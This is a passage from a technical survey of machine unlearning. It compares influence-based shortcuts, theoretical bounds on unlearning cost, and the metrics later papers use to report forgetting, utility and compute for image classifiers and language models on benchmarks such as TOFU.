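Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, try to reduce the compute each unlearning run takes by ignoring examples that hardly affected the model. They estimate the influence of every training example, meaning how much the model's predictions would change if it had been trained without that example. They then drop the least influential examples from the forget set, and sometimes also from the retain set, and run an existing unlearning method on the rest.

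They first checked that a model can do without these examples. When they retrained a network on CIFAR-10 without the least influential 60% of the forget set, it still classified 97.7% of the omitted images correctly, compared with 91.2% when they omitted the same number at random. They then applied the idea to the competition's top three entries:

| Entry | Full run | 60% of forget set dropped | Half of retain set also dropped | Total saving |
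|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan | 60.7 s | 53.6 s | 29.6 s | 51% |
| Kookmin | 24.0 s | 21.6 s | 11.6 s | 52% |
| Seif (retain set only) | 212.3 s | – | 110.4 s | 48% |

Most of the saving comes from shrinking the retain set, because the entries spend much of their time training on it. Accuracy on the full retain set fell from 100% to 97.3% for Kookmin and to 98.2% for Seif, and rose slightly for Fanchuan. Savings were much smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, where each class has fewer images and individual images matter more, Fanchuan saved 5% and Kookmin 10%. On a collection of 1.4 million questions from Yahoo Answers, dropping part of the forget set saved Fanchuan 2%.

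These times don't include computing the influence scores, which took 25,537 seconds (about seven hours) on CIFAR-10 with the method used for the table, running on one H100 graphics processor. Fanchuan saves 31 seconds per run, so it would need about 820 runs to make up that time. Kookmin would need about 2,050. Kleiman and colleagues also suggest a substitute that adds almost no computation: recording, during the original training, which examples produce only small adjustments to the model. It works only if the developer has access to those records.

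The savings are also relative to a full unlearning run, not to retraining. After tuning on CIFAR-10, Seif made 60 passes over the retain set, compared with four in the competition. That is twice as many passes as were used to train the competition's original model, so halving the time of such a run may not make it faster than retraining.

Dropping low-influence examples made no detectable difference on the competition's official metric. Fanchuan's $F$ on CIFAR-10 was 0.019 with the full forget set and 0.021 with 60% of it dropped, which is within the margins of error. But this test reduced only the forget set, so it doesn't cover the runs that saved about 50%. It also used only 20 models of each kind, so the largest finite epsilon is 2.9, which still scores 0.03 on the competition's scale. If Kleiman and colleagues kept that scale, an average of 0.02 means that the attacks perfectly separated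 unlearned from retrained models on at least three in ten images, even when the full forget set was used. In that case, only a very bad shortcut would score noticeably lower.

This approach also raises a problem of principle, because it filters out some people's deletion requests before unlearning begins. The low influence of their data on the model's accuracy suggests that the model retains little about them, but doesn't guarantee it. Kleiman and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates, for example, can each have little influence because the others are still there. Their bound on the error of the influence estimates applies when the omitted examples make up a small part of the data, but the largest savings come from omitting half of it.

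### Theoretical limits on the savings

For simpler models than neural networks, it is possible to prove how much cheaper than retraining unlearning can be. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025), in *When to Forget?*, study the ratio

$$\frac{T^U_e}{T^S_e},$$

where $T^U_e$ and $T^S_e$ are the numbers of training steps that unlearning and retraining need to bring the error on the retain data within $e$ of the lowest possible value. Each step uses one example. The ratio compares the best possible algorithms on the hardest possible problems, so a particular task may be easier.

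The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The loss function must be strongly convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and a minimum amount of curvature. It must also be Lipschitz, which limits how much any one example can influence the model. Unlearning starts exactly at the lowest point of the loss on the full data, and the algorithm can't use the forget data. The result must satisfy a guarantee much like the competition's, but for every possible forget set.

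Under these conditions, Van Waerebeke and colleagues find three regimes. If the developer tolerates a fairly large error, adding random noise to the model's parameters hides the forget set well enough without further training. With a stricter error target, the developer adds noise and then fine-tunes on the retain set, which can take provably fewer steps than retraining. The bound on the ratio of unlearning steps to retraining steps here scales with the square of the forget set's share of the data, so reducing that share from 10% to 1% lowers the bound a hundredfold. If the target is very strict, no algorithm of this type can do asymptotically better than retraining, because both procedures spend most of their steps averaging out the randomness of individual examples, and a good starting point hardly helps with that.

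The boundaries between the regimes depend on epsilon, the size of the forget set and the number of parameters. The noise shows why. Its standard deviation for each parameter is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}\cdot r_f\cdot\frac{L}{\mu},$$

where $r_f$ is the forget set's share of the data, $L$ the limit on an example's pull and $\mu$ the minimum curvature. For an epsilon of 1, a delta of 0.00001 and a forget set of 2%, this is about 0.097 $L/\mu$. The region that contains the solution has a radius of only 0.5 $L/\mu$. In a model with 27 parameters, the combined noise typically moves the model about that far, and most of the advantage over starting from scratch is gone. A ResNet-18 has about eleven million parameters.

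Unlearning algorithms can do better when they use the forget data. *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that the gradients of the retain data and the forget data cancel out where the original model's loss is lowest. Its algorithm corrects each training step with the known gradient of the forget data, which makes the steps less noisy. At low error targets, the algorithm asymptotically beats every algorithm of this type that ignores the forget set. This proof also requires strong convexity, so it doesn't show that the five competition entries that ignored the forget-set images were wrong to do so.

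Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, show that the difficulty of unlearning depends heavily on which examples the developer has to delete. If the forget data resembles the rest, simply training the original model further on the retain set and then adding noise works well. The time needed grows only logarithmically with the share of data deleted. Their bounds measure compute in full passes over the data, so they aren't directly comparable with bounds measured in single-example steps.

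Deleting even one example can take longer than retraining if that example is very different from the rest of the data. Suppose the task is to estimate the average of 1,000 numbers, where 999 of them average zero and the other is 1,000,000. The overall average is 1,000. An algorithm that unlearns the outlier starts at 1,000 and has to get back to zero, whereas retraining might start much closer. A more extreme outlier moves the starting point farther away, without limit. The Lipschitz assumption in *When to Forget?* prevents this by limiting each example's influence, but it excludes ordinary least-squares regression.

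Allouah and colleagues propose to prevent the problem during the original training. For each parameter, their algorithm discards the largest and smallest gradient values and averages the rest, so that outliers can't distort the model. In a regression test with 1,000 synthetic examples, unlearning could be ten times slower without this precaution. It also protects against attackers who insert unusual examples and later request their deletion to force heavy computation. But the developer must take the precaution before knowing which examples people will ask to delete, and the proof again requires strong convexity.

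Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Their loss functions have many low points, and training usually stops before reaching any of them exactly. The formulas therefore can't predict how long Fanchuan or Kookmin will take on a new problem. The proofs of forgetting don't apply either, which is why these methods need checks that take so much compute. The reasoning about starting points is more likely to carry over. Unlearning can save a lot of time when the original model is already close to what retraining would produce and the erase phase doesn't push it far away. Sebastian resets 99% of the weights, so it loses much of that advantage. Unusual examples in the forget set probably reduce it too.

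## How later work reports the trade-offs

The competition multiplied forgetting quality by two accuracy ratios and limited running time. Later papers mostly report the three quantities in other ways. Some average the gaps between the unlearned and retrained models, and some plot forgetting against utility. Others hold one quantity fixed, or compare a distance between model outputs with compute. The same runs can produce a different best method depending on how the results are reported.

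### Averaging the gaps to the retrained model

An average gap takes $K$ measures, finds how far the unlearned model is from the retrained model on each, and averages the results:

$$\text{average gap} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|m_k(\text{unlearned}) - m_k(\text{retrained})\right|.$$

In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) measure forgetting by the error rate on the forget set and by the share of forget-set images that a membership inference attack classifies as unused in training. They also measure accuracy on the retain set and on the test set. They then average the gaps between the unlearned and retrained models on these four measures. This average requires far fewer models than the competition's epsilon, and it gives no bonus for being more accurate than the retrained model.

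Very different failures can add up to the same average, though. In one of their tests, a ResNet-50 (a larger relative of ResNet-18) had to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10. EU-k resets the last layers of the network and trains them again on the retain set, while CF-k only fine-tunes those layers. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

| Model | Forget-set error | Judged unused in training | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap |
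|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 5.56 | 11.68 | 100.00 | 94.17 | 0 |
| EU-k | 4.54 | 7.94 | 95.53 | 87.34 | 4.02 |
| CF-k | 0.01 | 0.53 | 100.00 | 94.16 | 4.18 |

EU-k and CF-k are almost tied, but most developers would prefer one to the other, because EU-k loses 6.83 points of test accuracy while CF-k keeps its accuracy and barely forgets anything.

The Tug of War score multiplies instead of averaging. With $g$ for the accuracy gap on each set, written as a fraction,

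$$\text{Tug of War} = (1-g_{\text{forget}})(1-g_{\text{retain}})(1-g_{\text{test}}).$$

A perfect match scores 1, and a gap close to 1 on any set pulls the whole score towards zero, so a collapsed model scores badly. When the gaps are small, however, the product is close to one minus their sum, so the score behaves like an average. On the figures above, CF-k hardly forgets but scores 0.94, clearly higher than EU-k's 0.88, partly because the score leaves out the membership inference attack.

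Average gaps also depend heavily on which data the model has to forget. Fan and colleagues searched for the hardest forget set by alternately unlearning a candidate set and changing the candidates to favour images on which the unlearned model still did well. They also reversed the search to find the easiest set. When ResNet-18 had to forget 10% of CIFAR-10, CF-k's average gap was 4.36 on a random forget set, 0.08 on the hardest and 27.24 on the easiest. The retrained model classified every image in the hardest set correctly without having seen them, so a method that barely changes the original model matches it almost perfectly. On the easiest set, the retrained model got 43% of the images wrong, compared with 0.1% for CF-k. An average gap therefore means little without the retrained model's own scores.

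Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, give another reason to be cautious about the average gap. They tested unlearning 1% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18. The original model, with no unlearning, had an average gap of 3.88, while AMUN, which fine-tunes the model on slightly altered images, had a gap of 3.94. The original model still classified all the forget-set images correctly, whereas AMUN overshot, with 87.9% accuracy on them against 94.2% for the retrained model.

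They also computed three different averages from the same runs, and a different method came first on each. Their own method, ReGUn, came first on the main average, which combines three accuracies with a strong membership inference attack. Bad Teacher came first when the average included only test accuracy and that attack. SalUn came first, narrowly ahead of plain fine-tuning, when the average included all three accuracies and a simpler attack. Reporting only one average would hide how easily the ranking changes, though some of these differences may be noise because each method was run only three times.

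### Plotting forgetting against utility

A developer can use a plot to rule out every method that falls short of the Pareto frontier without choosing weights for forgetting and accuracy.

Mirlach and colleagues draw such plots for methods that train on two losses, one for forgetting and one for retention. They rewrite the training objective as

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{forget}} + w\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

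and vary $w$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Each value gives one point, with test accuracy on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis shows how far the attack's success against the unlearned model differs from its success against the retrained one. A single setting could make a method look forgetful or accurate merely because its authors chose that setting, and a whole curve makes this much harder.

On CIFAR-10, several methods clustered in the same region of the plot. The plot was more informative for a small vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. There, many methods forgot more only by losing test accuracy, while ReGUn's accuracy stayed fairly stable. ReGUn trains the model to treat forget-set images like images it has never trained on. It takes a batch of these unseen images with the same mix of classes, averages the original model's predictions for them, and moves the predictions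 on the forget set towards that average.

The plot has only two axes, so it doesn't show accuracy on the retain and forget sets. Methods without an adjustable weight appear as single points, which makes them look less flexible than they may be. Tiny differences can also determine which methods are on the frontier, as *Deep Unlearn* showed with its conflicting rankings.

The plot also omits compute, which Mirlach and colleagues report separately as running times and an operation count. Each ReGUn step adds only one forward pass through the original model to an ordinary training update, which is little extra work. But the developer also needs labelled images that were not used in training. In these experiments, Mirlach and colleagues set aside 10% of the available training images, which could otherwise have made the original model more accurate.

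### Holding one quantity fixed

Fixing one quantity makes the other two easier to compare. The competition fixed time, but fixing the level of forgetting would arguably be more useful, since a developer could then see which method reaches a required standard with the least loss of accuracy and the least compute.

Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, set how much the deletions change the make-up of the training data. Real requests may come mostly from one group of people, which leaves the retain set unbalanced. To imitate this, they delete mainly from certain classes until the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the retained data, a measure of how much the two distributions differ, reaches 0.104. This figure describes how difficult the task is and does not measure how well any method forgets.

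Their method is certified, meaning it has a mathematical guarantee of forgetting under stated assumptions. It moves the model towards the retrained one in several steps, each small enough that a local approximation of the loss is reliable, and then adds noise. The closer the steps bring the model to the retrained one, the less noise the guarantee requires. The table compares the method with an earlier certified method by Zhang and colleagues (2024), which takes one large step. The F1 gap is the retrained model's F1 score minus the unlearned model's, and F1 equals accuracy on these tasks.

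| Data | F1 gap, earlier method | F1 gap, new method | Time, earlier method | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.18 | 1.37 | 14.03 s | 48.23 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.28 | 3.15 | 47.70 s | 158.20 s |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 11.20 | 4.09 | 105.13 s | 354.72 s |

The new method cuts the loss of accuracy by roughly two thirds but takes a little over three times as long. Reporting both figures shows the trade-off much more clearly than an average would, because a developer can see how much accuracy the extra time preserves.

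A different fixed value could have changed the comparison. At divergences from 0.02 to 0.08 on CIFAR-10, the new method took 92 to 96 seconds, only a little over twice as long as the earlier one. The gaps are also measured against different retrained models, which scored 78.43 on CIFAR-10 for the earlier method and 76.79 for the new one. Measured against the higher score, the new method's gap would have been 4.79 instead of 3.15, still about half the earlier method's. Guo and Cao state that their method is faster than retraining but give no retraining time, so readers can't calculate how much time it saves.

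### Setting distances between outputs against compute

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, come closest to showing all three quantities together. Their measure, KLoM, stands for KL divergence of margins. A margin is the model's score for the correct class relative to its scores for the other classes. For an image $x$,

$$\text{KLoM}(x) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{margins of retrained models on } x,\ \text{margins of unlearned models on } x\big).$$

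A KLoM of zero means that the two distributions are identical. The researchers calculate KLoM from 100 models of each kind for images in the forget, retain and validation sets, and report the mean and the 95th percentile. They then plot these values against each method's compute, as a share of full retraining.

Including all three sets prevents a method from scoring well by ruining the model. A classifier that guesses at random would pass the main attack in *Deep Unlearn*, much as Kookmin's weak CIFAR-100 model did, but it would score poorly on KLoM because its margins differ greatly from a retrained model's. The 95th percentile also reveals more about badly protected people than the competition's average does, although results for the worst 5% can still be much worse. KLoM is limited as a privacy measure because it averages over a distribution, so a rare output that distinguishes an unlearned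 model from a retrained one may hardly affect it, whereas epsilon depends on the most revealing difference.

The plots favour their own method, Datamodel Matching. It addresses a problem with methods that push up the model's error on the forget set: nobody knows how far to push. Each image has its own target, namely the error a retrained model would make on it, and such methods often overshoot for some images while others are still unfinished. Datamodel Matching first predicts the retrained model's output on an image by subtracting the estimated influence $\beta_i(x)$ of every forget-set example $i$ from the original model's output:

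$$\text{predicted output}(x) = f_x(\text{original}) - \sum_{i \in \text{forget set}} \beta_i(x).$$

The method then fine-tunes the original model to reproduce the predicted outputs. When Georgiev and colleagues used the true outputs of retrained models as targets instead, fine-tuning took less than 5% of the compute of retraining, while training from scratch took more than 60% to reach the same result on the forget set. Fine-tuning on predicted outputs worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on true ones.

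But the horizontal axis leaves out the compute needed to estimate the influences, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as a one-time requirement. They tried estimates based on 1,000 to 40,000 trained models. If training each model took as much compute as a retraining, and every deletion then saved 95% of a retraining, the savings would equal the compute used for the estimates after about 1,050 deletions with 1,000 models and about 42,000 with 40,000 models. A faster estimation method used a thousandth of the compute but led to worse forgetting.

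### Language models

Few developers can afford to train a large language model from scratch twice, so there is often no retrained model to compare with the unlearned one. TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this problem by using 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions about each. A model learns about these authors only during fine-tuning, so producing the reference model only requires repeating the fine-tuning without the authors to be forgotten.

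TOFU measures forget quality as a p-value. For each question about a forgotten author, the evaluator calculates a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a correct one, adjusted for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distribution curves of the unlearned model's truth ratios and the reference model's. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a distance at least that large, so a high p-value means the test did not detect a difference between the models.

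TOFU's model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores. The scores come from applying three measures (the probability of the correct answer, word overlap with it, and a version of the truth ratio) to three sets of questions, which cover the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts. A harmonic mean stays close to the lowest scores, so a model can't make up for a collapse in one area by doing well in the others.

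The p-value is a poor measure of how much a model has forgotten, because it also depends on the number of questions. If the largest distance between the curves is 0.15, forgetting looks excellent with 40 questions, which is 1% of TOFU (p ≈ 0.76), but looks like a failure with 400 (p ≈ 0.0002).

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, use TOFU's questions but score the answers by their word overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. They report the forget and retain scores separately because a single number would obscure the trade-off. The methods had to remove 5% of the authors from two models with about eight billion parameters each:

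| Model and score | No unlearning | GD | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, forget | 49.8 | 43.5 | 47.9 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1, retain | 50.2 | 48.7 | 50.4 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3, forget | 43.6 | 20.9 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3, retain | 43.4 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 24.7 |

GD raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. KL also raises the error on the forget set but keeps the other answers close to the original model's. NPO trains the model to disprefer the answers it should forget. On Llama, NPO lowered the forget score by 22.8 points, but it also lowered the retain score, which covers authors the model should have remembered, by 15.8 points, more than two thirds as much. On Qwen, GD did better than NPO on both scores.

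These results don't include a score for a model that never learned about the forgotten authors. Such a model's answers would still share some common words with the correct ones, so the right forget score is not zero, and the results don't show whether 27.0 is too high or too low. A low score can also come from a broken model. When Lin and colleagues gave a search tool to the Qwen model unlearned with GD, its forget score dropped to 4.1, but it returned empty answers to 58% of the questions.

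Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, define forget quality differently again, as the share of its original accuracy that the model loses on questions about the target facts:

$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}.$$

Later work also measures general reasoning and tests whether the removed facts come back. One method, PALU, makes the model uncertain about the first words of an answer. On MQuAKE, a set of questions about real-world facts, PALU reached a forget quality of 93.0% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the model kept only 49.9% of its original reasoning score. Another method, RMU, kept 99.2% of the reasoning score but removed the facts poorly.

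The 93.0% figure needs some caution because a breakdown for the same model gives PALU a forget quality of only 21.0% on direct questions, and none of its seven question types reaches 93%. However, the breakdown doesn't name its dataset, which may not be MQuAKE. Qian and colleagues also found that rounding a model's weights to save memory, a routine step before release, can undo forgetting. On Llama, it brought back 82% of the direct answers that NPO had apparently removed. This can happen when NPO's changes to the weights are smaller than the rounding.

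Neither language-model paper includes compute in its main results. Lin and colleagues list training settings, such as five passes over the forget set, but these aren't enough to work out how much compute is saved compared with retraining. The image papers report compute better, although each leaves out some computation that a developer would have to run.

### Whether forgetting must cost utility

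Forgetting need not reduce accuracy on the remaining data if it means matching a retrained model. Fan and colleagues' retrained models, which had forgotten perfectly by this definition, still classified the whole CIFAR-10 retain set correctly. But losing data can lower accuracy on new images. When Mirlach and colleagues retrained without half of the images, test accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.3%. An unlearning method that matches retraining will have the same loss. Any further loss comes from trying to save compute. The fine-tuning experiment by Georgiev and colleagues suggests that much of the difficulty of matching retraining comes from not knowing how the retrained model would behave.

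The conflict is harder to escape when forgetting means making the model worse on the forget set. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out when a small change to the weights must also harm the model on the retain set. Let $g_r$ and $g_f$ be the gradients of the average loss on the retain and forget sets, which point in the direction that increases each loss fastest. The developer wants a change $\Delta w$ that solves

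$$\min_{\Delta w}\ g_r\cdot\Delta w \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_f\cdot\Delta w \ge Q,\quad \|\Delta w\|\le R,$$

where $Q$ is the required increase in loss on the forget set and $R$ is the largest step allowed. Their measure of hardness is the dot product $\kappa = g_r\cdot g_f$, which is large when both losses rise in the same direction. Harm to the retain set is unavoidable exactly when

$$\kappa > \sqrt{\|g_r\|^2\|g_f\|^2 - \frac{Q^2\|g_r\|^2}{R^2}}.$$

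The condition is easier to understand as an angle. Let $q = Q/(R\|g_f\|)$ be the required increase as a fraction of the largest increase a step of this size could achieve. Forgetting must then reduce utility if the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds $\sqrt{1-q^2}$. For $q = 0.6$ the threshold is 0.8, so the gradients must be within about 37 degrees of each other. For $q = 0.1$ they must be within about 6 degrees. Modest forgetting therefore usually doesn't have to reduce utility at first, unless the forget and retain sets are nearly identical.

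This result relies on a linear approximation of the loss over one small step. The gradients change as the model changes, so Chen and colleagues can predict that the next step will do harm, but not how far accuracy will have fallen by the end. A later repair phase might also restore what one step damaged. The measure counts any increase in loss on the forget set as progress, even after that loss exceeds what retraining would produce.

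A developer who has kept the weights from before fine-tuning can restore them, which removes everything the fine-tuning taught. If some of that was useful, the developer has to repeat that part of the fine-tuning. Developers usually have no such saved copy for a fact that the model learned at some point in its original training. Success at removing TOFU's invented authors is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove real-world facts like those in MQuAKE.

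### Choosing a target for the purpose

Nearly all these measures treat the retrained model as the ideal. Georgiev and colleagues point out that this is partly a choice, since any useful model that doesn't depend on the forget set could serve as the reference. Retraining is a natural standard for a privacy request, even if the retrained model still classifies the person's photograph correctly. In the hardest forget set, the retrained model classified every image correctly.

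When the data to be removed is corrupted, a retrained model can be the wrong target for unlearning. Suppose someone has planted 1,000 mislabelled images in a training set and the developer has found 300 of them. A model retrained without those 300 still learns from the other 700, so an unlearning method that matches it perfectly also reproduces the errors they cause. A model trained on clean data would be a better standard, and accuracy on correctly labelled test images would be a better measure than a membership inference attack. Retraining can also be the wrong target for removing dangerous knowledge, since a retrained model may infer the missing facts from the data that remains.

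The purpose of unlearning should determine how much weight forgetting quality, utility and compute each get. Someone answering deletion requests should first limit how identifiable the worst-protected person may be, and only then compare accuracy and compute. Someone repairing a faulty model can put accuracy on clean data first and accept that traces of the deleted examples remain. If the fault is doing harm while the model is in use, speed may matter more than either accuracy or complete forgetting.
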